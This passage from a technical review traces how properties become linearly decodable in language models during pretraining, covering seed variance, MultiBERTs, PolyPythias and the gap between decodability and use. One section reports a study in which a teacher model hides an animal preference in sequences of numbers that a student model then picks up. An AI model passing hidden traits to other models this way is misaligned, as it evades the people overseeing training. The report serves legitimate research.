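- The split decides which labelled examples train the probe and which ones test it. Here too the network stays the same.

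If the three are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{pretraining}} + \sigma^2_{\text{probe}} + \sigma^2_{\text{split}}$$

The first term takes by far the most compute to measure. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues needed 10 to 60 minutes to train a probe, whereas one MultiBERTs pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Measuring only the last two terms is faster, but it leaves out part of the result's uncertainty.

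Changing only the probe's random seed can change its accuracy a lot when there is little test data. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which tests models for knowledge of syntax, reports probe accuracy for three probe seeds on each of seven models. Accuracy was 0.625 with all three seeds on one model, but 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 on the base version of Gemma-4 E4B. All the scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items. If so, the scores of 0.479 and 0.625 differ by seven items.

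### Four splits of the same data

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* contains a good example of the third source. Besides the sentiment and syntax probes, it trained a probe on moral judgements that depend on a combination of words. In one pair of sentences, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. The paper used 160 such pairs for training and 40 for testing. It probed 37 checkpoints of the 1B OLMo 2, spaced 1,000 steps apart, and defined the onset as the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, reached 0.70.

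Four random splits gave onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, with a mean of 5,500 and a sample standard deviation of about 1,700. The paper lists the onset as 5,000 because the average of the four accuracy curves crosses 0.70 there. That step can differ from the mean of the four separate onsets.

The spread in onset is wide because accuracy rises slowly near the threshold. The probe's accuracy levelled off at only 0.77, and at step 5,000 it was 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.025 between splits. An error in accuracy moves the onset by roughly that error divided by the slope of the curve. If accuracy gains 0.015 per 1,000 steps, an error of 0.025 moves the onset by about 1,700 steps. The sentiment probe went from near chance to near its plateau within about one checkpoint interval, so the same error would hardly move its onset.

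These four numbers don't measure how much the onset varies between pretraining seeds. All four probes used activations from the same 37 checkpoints of the same run, and a given sentence produced the same activations each time. If a second pretraining run of the same model learned the distinction only at step 15,000, the four onsets from the first run would still be 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The 1,700 steps estimate the split term in the formula above and perhaps part of the probe term, so the total uncertainty is probably at least that large, but we can't tell from these data how much larger.

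Even the variation between splits is enough to undermine one of the paper's comparisons. The paper puts the moral probe's onset (5,000) before the syntax probe's (6,000), but in two of the four splits the moral probe's onset comes after 6,000. The syntax onset comes from only one split, and the paper acknowledges that it did not test how much the other three probes depend on the seed. It is more careful when it divides the simpler moral vocabulary data into six categories. Each test set there has 16 examples, and the paper draws no conclusion from the difference between a score of 16 and one of 14.

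### The MultiBERTs

The 25 MultiBERTs are the best-known attempt to measure the pretraining term. Each run started from different initial weights and used a different order of the training text. Sellam and colleagues compared the finished models with the original BERT on standard benchmarks. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the 25 reruns, but it scored higher than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and lower than all of them on the reading-comprehension questions of SQuAD. Sellam and colleagues think differences in the training setup may explain part of this, along with chance.

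They also devised a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, to combine the uncertainty from the pretraining seeds with the uncertainty from a limited test set. Suppose there are R runs and N test examples, and a(r, e) is the score of run r on example e. The method draws R runs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, does the same with the N examples, and calculates the average score over everything it has drawn:

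$$\bar a = \frac{1}{R\,N}\sum_{\text{drawn } r}\;\sum_{\text{drawn } e} a(r, e)$$

Repeating this many times gives a distribution of averages, and the width of that distribution measures the uncertainty. The same calculation would work for a probe's accuracy at one checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues proved their result for scores that are averages over examples, and conjectured that it extends to others such as AUROC. Only five of the MultiBERTs have intermediate checkpoints, though, so the estimate of the spread between runs would be rough.

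Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed those five runs, adding their own early checkpoints. Probe scores differed little between seeds at any point in training. Scores for semantic tagging varied somewhat more than those for part of speech, because semantic tagging has many small classes. The centre of gravity also varied little, so each property was easiest to read at about the same depth in every run.

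The runs learned the same property equally well and in the same layers, but stored it along different directions. At every checkpoint, the angle between probes for the same property in two different runs was above 80°. Two random lines are 88° apart, and random subspaces with many dimensions are somewhat closer, so an angle just above 80° is roughly what unrelated probes would give.

The numbering of the 768 positions in a BERT activation vector is arbitrary. If you shuffle the positions in a trained BERT and change all the weights to match, the network produces exactly the same output for every text. A new probe would score exactly as well on it, but a probe trained before the shuffle would read the wrong positions. Nothing in the training objective favours one arrangement over another, so the random initial weights strongly influence which one a run ends up with.

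### Reusing a probe on another run

A probe trained on one run will therefore probably fail on another. As a simplified case, suppose two classes form round clouds of equal size, with centres four standard deviations apart. The best linear probe projects the data onto the line between the centres. Along a line at angle φ to that one, the centres are only 4 cos φ standard deviations apart but the clouds are just as wide, so accuracy falls as φ grows towards 90°.

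| Angle between the two directions | Separation that the probe sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 | 98% |
| 60° | 2.0 | 84% |
| 80° | 0.7 | 64% |
| 88° | 0.1 | 53% |

These figures assume that the probe's decision threshold has been reset for the new network and that its direction points the right way. Subspace angles never exceed 90° and discard the sign, so a transferred probe could just as well rank the classes in reverse and score below 50%.

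Researchers can compare training runs by training a new probe on each, using the same labelled text. The probes' scores, codelengths and layers are comparable between runs, but their weights are not. Methods that rely on a direction found in one run, such as removing a property by deleting that direction from the activations, don't transfer either, so researchers have to find the direction again after a new pretraining run.

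### Initial weights or data?

Every MultiBERTs run changes both the initial weights and the order of the text, so the 80° figure can't separate their effects. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' own early runs accidentally provided a comparison, since they shared the official runs' initial weights but used a slightly different corpus. Probes on the two versions were about 60° apart, so sharing the initial weights kept two runs closer than sharing the text did.

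An angle of 60° is still large, as the table shows, so sharing a starting point is not enough for a probe to transfer from one version to the other. The comparison also covers only the first 40,000 of two million steps, and the two versions might have drifted further apart after that.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the two factors more cleanly, although without probes. They used versions of the 160M Pythia that share their initial weights, their data order, both or neither. In each trial they fine-tuned one model, the teacher, to favour one animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers and measured how much the animal's probability rose in its output. Control students learned from numbers written by a model without the preference.

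| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A preference hidden in numbers can pass more easily between models with similar internal workings. Shared initial weights mattered more for this than a shared data order, which fits the angles in BERT. But in a set of OLMo models trained on different corpora, a shared corpus helped more (48% of students above every control) than shared initial weights did (37%). Initial weights seem to matter more than the order of the text or small changes to it, but perhaps not more than the choice of corpus.

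### PolyPythias

The BERT results come from one size of one type of model. Van der Wal and colleagues extended the evidence to GPT-type models by training 45 new Pythia models. With the five existing models, this gave ten runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters), and each run has 154 checkpoints. The seed changes the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. The software shuffles whole documents before it packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so even the individual sequences differ between runs. The 160M size also has versions that vary only the initial weights or only the batches, and Tang and colleagues used some of these.

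The study used the same kind of probes as for BERT on seven of the nine BERT tasks, leaving out question answering and inference. Macro-F1 began to improve at around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then stayed level for most tasks, apart from a late decline in the smallest models. The codelength ratio followed the same timetable, and BERT's steep phase also came between these steps. Final F1 was higher in larger models for every kind of task. Size made little difference to the codelength ratio on grammatical tasks, but on semantic ones such as names and sentiment, models above 100M parameters ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower (lower is better).

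The angles between consecutive checkpoints rose until about step 1,000, remained high until step 10,000, and then fell to around 20° by the end of training. They roughly followed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights and peaked at about step 2,000.

To compare model sizes, van der Wal and colleagues joined each size's values for all tasks and checkpoints into one series and correlated the series. The average correlation was 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angles. (The arctan in the paper's averaging formula must be a mistake for the inverse hyperbolic tangent, since with arctan no average could exceed 0.66.) They conclude that small models are a reliable guide to the trajectories of larger ones.

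I would read these correlations only as evidence of a shared overall shape. Correlation ignores differences in level and scale, and any two series that start low, rise at about the same time and stay high will correlate strongly. Pooling the tasks adds to the agreement, because a task that is hard for one model size is usually hard for the others. Onsets can differ by a factor of two between sizes even when the correlation is 0.99.

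The correlations also compare model sizes, and the angles compare successive checkpoints of one run. Neither tests whether two runs use the same directions. Van der Wal and colleagues write that token representations "remain similar across seeds", but they show only that scores, codelengths and rates of change are similar. PolyPythias reports no comparable measurement to the BERT finding of more than 80° between runs, so it neither supports nor contradicts that finding.

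### Runs that go wrong

Two of the ten runs at 410M, seeds 3 and 4, performed much worse than the others. Van der Wal and colleagues identified them by their final accuracy on four benchmarks, which was more than two standard deviations from the mean for that size, and by sudden spikes in their training loss. They confirmed this with a third method, which calculated 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as average size and variance, and fitted a model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in sequence. The two outliers skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one, and they departed from the normal sequence long before their accuracy dropped. The method is of limited use as an early warning, because predicting a run's final performance required data from at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

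None of the 40 smaller runs was an outlier. The 410M models were also less regular even with the two outliers excluded. Their first change of state came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, while in the 160M models it came at step 2,000. This is some reason not to assume that larger models are as consistent as small ones.

Another multi-seed collection had a similar problem. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used GPT-2 models released with five seeds per size, but left out one seed because of a known fault in the medium-sized model. Two bad runs in ten would put the chance of drawing one at 20%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%. A researcher with a single run should at least check its loss curve for spikes before probing it.

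### Similar scores, different predictions

Runs with nearly identical probe scores can still give different probabilities for the next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions of five PolyPythias runs at each model size. The predictions converged between steps 16 and 256, as the models learned how common each token is. From step 256 to about 2,000 they diverged sharply as the models began to use context, although every run was getting better at prediction. After that, the predictions of the larger models slowly converged again, while those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

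The runs differed mostly on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words such as determiners and prepositions converged early and stayed close. The five 410M runs include seed 3, an outlier, so the figures for that size may overstate how much normal runs differ.

Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice answers, measuring agreement between runs with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, perhaps because all the models were making the same simple mistakes, and then settled at about 0.5. So two runs with the same accuracy still differ in many of the questions they get right. By extension, conclusions about broad grammatical classes should carry over between runs better than conclusions about individual rare names, but none of these studies tested this with probes.

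### What a single run can show

One healthy run is decent evidence for the order in which properties become decodable if the gaps between them are wide. In BERT, part of speech converged by about step 10,000 and coreference by about step 100,000, and the variation between five seeds was small compared with that gap. One run also gives the timing of the steep phase to within a few thousand steps, since that phase fell between roughly steps 1,000 and 10,000 in all the BERT and Pythia runs. The same run shows the depth at which a property is easiest to decode, although only the five BERT runs provide evidence that this depth is stable.

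A single run can't establish that a property lies along the same direction in other runs, or that a small gap between two onsets is real. If the split alone gives each onset a standard deviation of 1,700 steps, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2,400, so a gap of 1,000 steps is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging over many splits reduces this variation, but not the unknown variation from the pretraining seed.

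### Models above 1 billion parameters

The largest models in these multi-seed probing studies have 410 million parameters. To extend the results for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 to other training runs, we have to assume that runs of larger models resemble one another as runs of smaller models do.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides some evidence from benchmarks. It tests whether a model benefits from a short initial phase of training on artificial data, and repeats its main experiment at 3B parameters with three seeds. Without the extra phase, the average score over many tasks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Training first on an artificial bracket language raised it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Results on BLiMP's grammar tests were less stable. The baseline alone varied by 1.6 points, and the effect of the extra phase ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to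 a gain of 0.9, so it was unclear whether the phase helped or hurt.

Models suitable for a probing study exist. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2-7B models that another group trained from different seeds on 210 billion tokens each, with 21 intermediate checkpoints. However, those checkpoints were not public when PolyPythias appeared.

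## Does a property become decodable before the model can use it?

A probe curve shows when a property becomes decodable, but not when the model can use it. To find that out, researchers run a behavioural test at the same checkpoints, ideally on the same sentences, and compare the two curves. The property may become decodable before the model's answers reflect it, the answers may improve first, or both may change together.

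The way a language model produces its output makes one of these orders much easier to observe than the others. The last layer ends in a vector h, and the model scores each token v in its vocabulary by multiplying h with that token's own list of weights, w<sub>v</sub>, and adding up the products:

$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$$

A linear probe does the same calculation with its own weights. A probe on h could copy the model's weights for "is" and "are" and choose between them exactly as the model does. With enough labelled examples, it should do at least as well as the model, so any gap will nearly always favour the probe. The model's answers can improve before the probe's only if the probe has too few examples, reads a different layer, or tests something other than what the behavioural test measures. In the RoBERTa results, probe scores levelled off before BLiMP scores did, but this can't settle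 the order because the probes predicted labels for words, while BLiMP compared whole sentences.

### Pairs listed in a prompt

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives the probe and the model the same task. Each prompt lists several entities with a one-word task for each, continues with distracting text, and ends with a question about one entity's task. The pairs are newly drawn for every prompt, so the model can't have learned the answer in pretraining. The model is correct if it scores the right word highest among 25 candidates. The probe has to predict the same word from the activation vector at the end of the question.

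For prompts with six entity-word pairs, chance accuracy is set at 16.7% rather than the 4% expected from guessing among all 25 words. A probe that detects only which six words appear in the prompt, and not which entity each belongs to, would be right one time in six by guessing among them.

The accuracy of a probe on a fixed middle layer rose during pretraining in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B Pythia models, ending at 65 to 71%. In the 160M and 410M models, it did not rise significantly and ended close to chance, so there is no good evidence that these models represent the pairs in a form that a linear probe can read. The model's own answers improved much less. The table gives results for the 1.4B model on 400 prompts per checkpoint, with the probe's layer chosen separately at each checkpoint.

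| Step | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| 32,000 | 23.5% | 51.0% |
| 143,000 | 32.0% | 82.7% |

A second version of the experiment, with separate code and every public checkpoint of the 1.4B model, complicates the apparent finding that the property is decodable first. Probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97% and the model's accuracy reached 61%, but the two curves started to rise at about the same time. The estimated delay was a factor of 1.15 in training steps, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.63. The probe already beat chance at the first checkpoint, so its accuracy may have started rising before then. The curves differed clearly only in how steeply they rose and where they ended.

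A probe can be right where the model is wrong even if no information about the answer is lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the activation equals the label, and the model scores answer 0 as 0 and answer 1 as (label − 2). The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0, and a probe on the activation is right every time the model is wrong. But the second score is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so a classifier that received only the scores would also be right every time.

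They then trained one classifier on the 1.4B model's final activations and another on its scores for the 25 words. On the last checkpoint's errors the two had almost identical log loss (a difference of 0.007, 95% interval −0.179 to 0.162), so they found no sign that the activations held anything the scores lacked. Both classifiers did badly, though, with 14% accuracy from the activations and 18% from the scores. This test used differently worded prompts for training and testing, only 20 training examples per word, and the last layer, where the pairs are harder to decode than in the best layer. The 83% in the table may depend a good deal on these choices.

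The study also reports that probe accuracy rises in OLMo 2 1B and 13B, ending at 2.3 and 1.6 times chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating this as a replication. Their release lacks the code that produced the OLMo numbers, so readers can't check how they built the trials or chose the layers. Their 7B series has only six checkpoints and shows no significant trend.

### The output weights also have to learn

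A delay can arise simply because the output weights are themselves still in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, call these weights the readout. Let h and w be the activation vector and a token's readout weights at one checkpoint, and h′ and w′ the same two at a later one. The change in the token's score then has three parts:

$$h' \cdot w' - h \cdot w = (h' - h)\cdot w + h \cdot (w' - w) + (h' - h)\cdot(w' - w)$$

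A change in a model's behaviour between two checkpoints has three parts, which come from the activations changing, the readout changing, and both changing at once. A behavioural curve shows only their sum. The parts can be separated by taking activations from one checkpoint and scoring the tokens with the readout of another. For example, at step 1,000, Pythia-1B prefers "is" to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but the same activations scored with the final checkpoint's readout favour "are".

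In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly by step 512, when the model still chose between the two verb forms at random. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, so the words alone did not reveal whether the subject was singular or plural.

The readout was changing quickly at about this time. He and colleagues fitted one shared set of directions to the readout weights of 32 checkpoints and measured how much those directions grew, shrank and turned. In all three Pythia sizes they studied, the changes were most concentrated between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. They also probed the readout weights for 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. In the 160M model, the median accuracy rose from 50% at initialisation to 87%, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000. OLMo 2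 7B seemed to reorganise similarly early, but the pattern was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

For subject number, however, a slow readout is only part of the explanation. No readout from another intermediate checkpoint did better than chance on the 6.9B model's step-512 activations. If the readout had only been slow to develop, one from a later checkpoint should have worked. The activations probably also had to change until the direction encoding number lined up with the difference between the weights for "is" and "are".

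The final readout's benefit is also fragile. It raised the 1B model's accuracy on verb agreement at step 1,000 from 80.0% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers rotated it to match the original readout as closely as possible. The evidence that later readouts help is stronger for next-token prediction in general. The step-1,000 readout cut the loss on step-256 activations by 1.5 nats (about 2.2 bits) per token, and intermediate readouts kept an advantage after the same kind of rotation.

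To test the causal claim, they trained 31-million-parameter models with the readout's learning rate set to a quarter of the usual value, the usual value and four times that value. The typical readout direction peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32, respectively. The gap between a probe and the model's own output, measured on how common the next token is, closed by step 1,024 except in the slowest run, where it closed by step 2,048. Final losses were within 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, and the readout makes up 42% of these small models but about 10% of Pythia-1B, so the effect may well be weaker at larger sizes.

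This mechanism fits delays in the first few thousand steps, but it explains the listed pairs poorly, because their gap in the 1.4B model appeared after step 8,000, long after Pythia's readout had reorganised.

### Hard tasks and unfamiliar questions

The difficulty of a task also affects whether a delay is visible. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small models with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks ranging from copying to multiplication. On hard tasks, a linear probe could extract the correct next token from the last layer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. The models learned easy tasks such as copying within a few hundred steps, and the changes in their activations and answers came too close together to separate.

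Billa counts a task as learned once accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints. The log-probability of the right answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy was typically still between 0 and 15%. The right answer can gain probability for a long time before it becomes the model's most likely answer, so measuring only accuracy makes the delay between a property becoming decodable and the model using it look longer.

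*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports the widest gap among these studies between a probe's accuracy and the model's own. The researchers added a vector four times the usual size to the activations of one of nine numbered sentences, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe on the 32B Olmo 3 identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%), though a model with so little training probably can't understand the question. For the finished base model, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%.

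The probe learned from 288 labelled trials, whereas the model received no examples and had to interpret an unusual request. The model's later improvement may therefore reflect a better grasp of the question as much as better access to the answer. Part of the probe's accuracy also doesn't depend on the network's training. A probe on the untrained network reached 37.2%, because attention carries traces of such a large disturbance to later tokens even when the weights are random. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the set-up. When the researchers altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

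### Facts first, truth later

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe what at first looks like the opposite order, with the model using its knowledge before a probe can detect anything. They trained a one-layer transformer on four-token sequences, each made of two subject-attribute pairs. In 99% of the sequences both attributes are correct, as in "Paris" for the capital of France. In the rest, both are random. A false first attribute therefore means the second is random, so the model can't rely on memorized facts to predict it.

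The value of this warning can be calculated. If a fraction ρ of sequences is true and there are many possible attributes, a model that can tell true sequences from false ones lowers its average loss on the second attribute by the binary entropy of ρ:

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

Knowing whether a sequence is true provides one bit of information when half of the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive to encode truth is weak in the main experiment, and the encoding appeared later in runs with a larger share of true sequences.

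The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could distinguish true sequences from false ones only at about batch 7,500, after a million examples. Memorising has to come first because the model detects falsehood by comparing the attribute in the sequence with the one it memorised. In a true sequence, the contributions of the subject and the attribute largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. A probe applied before the rescaling did no better than always guessing the more common class.

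The two dates are for different properties, though. The model could recall facts at batch 1,000, and the truth of a sequence was decodable at batch 7,500. The model began to lower its confidence in the remembered answer after a false statement at about batch 7,500 too, so truth became decodable at about the same time as the model began to use it.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the comparison on checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, in what they call a preliminary analysis. They put either all true or all false statements before a factual statement, then measured how often the model completed the factual statement correctly, how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart, and how much less certain the model was after the false statements (the entropy gap).

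| Step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

All three began to rise between steps 1,000 and 3,000 and had completed at least half of that rise by step 10,000. The small model's two separate phases are hard to find here. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that training keeps introducing new facts to Pythia, so it is always memorising some facts while it already judges others. The probe's AUROC is also noisy. It dropped from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 and then recovered, so small differences in timing mean little.

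### One fact in six formats

A behavioural curve depends on the question asked, and this matters a great deal for facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, 100 of them from the main pretraining stage. The facts covered five relations, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. The study tested each fact in six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from several options, choosing the wrong one, and judging whether a statement is true.

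They wanted to know whether a fact, once learned, becomes available in every format at once, which they call co-emergence. For a fact f and a format t, they define E(f, t) as the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives the right answer, meaning that its probability for the answer's first token, adjusted for chance and averaged over ten wordings, exceeds 0.6. The model counts as competent at a format from the first checkpoint E(·, t) at which it reliably gives at least a quarter of the facts. If all formats draw on one store of facts, then

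$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

where E(f, t̄) is the earliest checkpoint at which the fact appears in any other format. For example, once the model can complete "The capital of France is" and is competent at multiple choice, it should pick Paris in a multiple-choice question too.

In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, it did not. For the 32B model the figure was 50.3%. Facts that first appeared in formats where the model has to produce the answer had appeared in other formats by the expected checkpoint in 40 to 90% of cases. For facts that first appeared in formats where the model only judges given options, the range was 3 to 42%. (Both ranges leave out the true-or-false format as a target, because the models became competent at it late.)

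These violations don't rule out a single store. Suppose the model stores each fact once, with a strength that grows during training, and multiple choice requires less strength than an open question. The model could then use a fact of medium strength in multiple choice but not in an open question, even when it could already answer a quarter of the open questions. The inequality would fail even with a single store. This account would predict the asymmetry between formats.

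Elhelo and colleagues partly address this by testing whether each fact has one strength and each format a fixed difficulty. If so, the log-probability of an answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format. They rejected this at every checkpoint of the 7B model, and in the finished model the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variance. Some interaction would arise anyway because a probability can't exceed 1, but 23% seems like more than that limit alone would produce.

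They trained no probes, so their study doesn't show when any of these facts became decodable. It does show that a model can pass one test of a fact and fail another for a long time. The delay between decodability and use therefore depends on which test counts as use, and a researcher could lengthen or shorten it by changing the test's format.

### Information that the model never uses

Some decodable information may serve no purpose in the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training older types of network to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed these networks' sentence vectors for tense and compared them with networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

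The probes decoded tense equally well whether or not it was useful for the network's task. For one network type, they scored 82.8% when tense wasn't useful and 82.9% when it was, against 50% for guessing. The probes' training and test sentences used different verbs, so the probes could not have memorised which verb forms were past. Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on a large body of text. The probes scored 61.4% on networks that started from random word vectors, compared with 82.5% on those that started from pretrained ones. In an experiment with artificial data, probes decoded a property from the networks well above chance even though it was noise with respect to their task.

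The objection that a probe can detect a property the model doesn't use is weaker for language models. Predicting the next word rewards sensitivity to almost any regularity in text, including tense, so a tense probe on Pythia probably detects something the model uses somewhere. But the objection still applies to any specific ability. Ravichander and colleagues show that a probe can score high even when the network doesn't need the property for the task in question. Similarly, the subject-number probe scores high on Pythia-6.9B at step 512, when the model can't yet choose the right verb.

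A low probe score can be more informative about a model's ability than a high one. If a well-trained linear probe on the last layer can't recover the answer from the activations, the model's output weights can't either, because they also compute a linear function of those activations. A last-layer probe that scores at chance despite having enough examples is therefore decent evidence that the model will fail. A probe score that rises during training shows that one precondition for an ability is developing, but not when the model gains the ability.

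To show that a model can act on decodable information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes. In a fully trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The probability of the right answer tended to rise, even when false sentences came before the question.

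Ravulapalli and Chadha did this across checkpoints on the task with listed pairs. They pushed the activations away from the word the model had chosen and towards another word, then let the remaining layers run as usual. In the 1.4B model at step 1,000, pushing towards the correct word fixed 9 of 324 errors. At step 8,000 it fixed 239 of 298, although the model's unaided accuracy was still only slightly above chance. Pushing towards the word the probe had decoded fixed 56 of those 298 errors, and 174 of 271 at the end of training, compared with 12 and 21 for a push of the same size in a random direction. The later layers could thus turn a suitable activation into the right answer long before the model regularly did so unaided. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that an artificial push may work through a direction the model doesn't normally use.

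## Why does decodability sometimes rise and then fall?

Most of the curves so far rise and then level off, but some fall. ALBERT's probe score for semantic roles peaked around step 150,000 of 1 million and then fell slightly, and probe scores in the smallest Pythia models decline late in training. Behavioural scores fall too. RoBERTa got its best score on one reasoning test at step 0. Multilingual models can also lose some of their cross-lingual alignment, the degree to which they represent a property the same way in different languages.

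A falling probe score means that the information has become harder for that kind of probe to extract, not that it has left the network, because the proof by Pimentel and colleagues applies to late checkpoints as well as early ones. Extraction can become harder for several unrelated reasons.

### Compression of unneeded information

One explanation is that a network first takes in a lot of information about its input and then discards what isn't useful for the training task. If so, the decodability of irrelevant properties should rise and later fall, while the decodability of relevant ones should keep improving.

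*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) probed all 360 checkpoints of the 7B Amber model for five properties: whether a statement is true, whether it is toxic, whether it violates someone's privacy, whether it expresses a stereotype, and whether someone has altered its capitalisation. The study trained a linear probe on the last token's vector at each of the 32 layers, which makes 11,520 probes per property. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. It rose early in training, then fluctuated for the rest of the run with no overall decline.

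The rise and fall appeared in a measurement separate from the study's linear probes. Qian and colleagues estimated how strongly each layer's activations T depend on the labels Y and on the first layer's activations X, which stand in for the input. The dependence on X rose briefly and then fell for the rest of training, while the dependence on Y kept rising. They call the two phases fitting and compression. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* attributes the rise and fall to the linear probes, but the labels became easier to decode during the compression phase.

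The early rise is also very short, taking up less than 0.3% of the training run. The published checkpoints showed only a steady fall in the dependence on X, which contradicted the two-phase pattern in earlier work. Qian and colleagues therefore retrained the model from random weights on the first checkpoint's data, saved checkpoints more often, and found the rise.

They call both quantities mutual information, but they estimated them with a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

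$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(X,T) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_T H)$$

K<sub>X</sub> is a table of similarities between every pair of the n sentences, computed from the vectors in X. Two sentences at distance d have similarity exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is a width the researcher chooses. K<sub>T</sub> is the same for T, and H subtracts averages. The result is large if sentences close together in X are also close together in T.

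This estimate depends on the vectors' size as well as their content. If all distances are tiny compared with σ, every similarity is close to 1 and the estimate is close to 0. If all distances are huge, each sentence resembles only itself and the estimate is again small. With a fixed σ, growth in the activations during training would therefore be enough to make the estimate rise and then fall. Growth in T alone can't easily explain the Amber result, because it would probably have lowered the dependence on Y as well. But X is also a layer of the network, so it changes at every checkpoint, and this would affect only the dependence on X, which is what fell.

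Whatever the cause, the model doesn't seem to have lost its representation of truth in the second half of training. Qian and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at the halfway checkpoint and added it to the activations of AmberChat, a fine-tuned version of the finished model. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%. Using the difference computed from AmberChat's own activations raised the share to 70%.

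### The dispute over compression

The two phases come from Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They started from the information bottleneck theory, in which a good representation keeps only the information about the input that it needs to predict the label. They trained small networks and tracked each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label. They found that most of the training went into compressing the input rather than fitting the labels. They attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches and argued that compression helps networks generalise to new data.

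Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) disputed all of this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the original result and then changed the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared.

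A single unit can show why. The unit computes tanh(wx), where the weight w grows during training and the input x is equally likely to be any of eight integers, −4 to −1 and 1 to 4. Mutual information between continuous quantities is not well defined in a network without noise, so researchers often round the activations first. The table gives the information about x, in bits, that remains after rounding the output to one decimal place.

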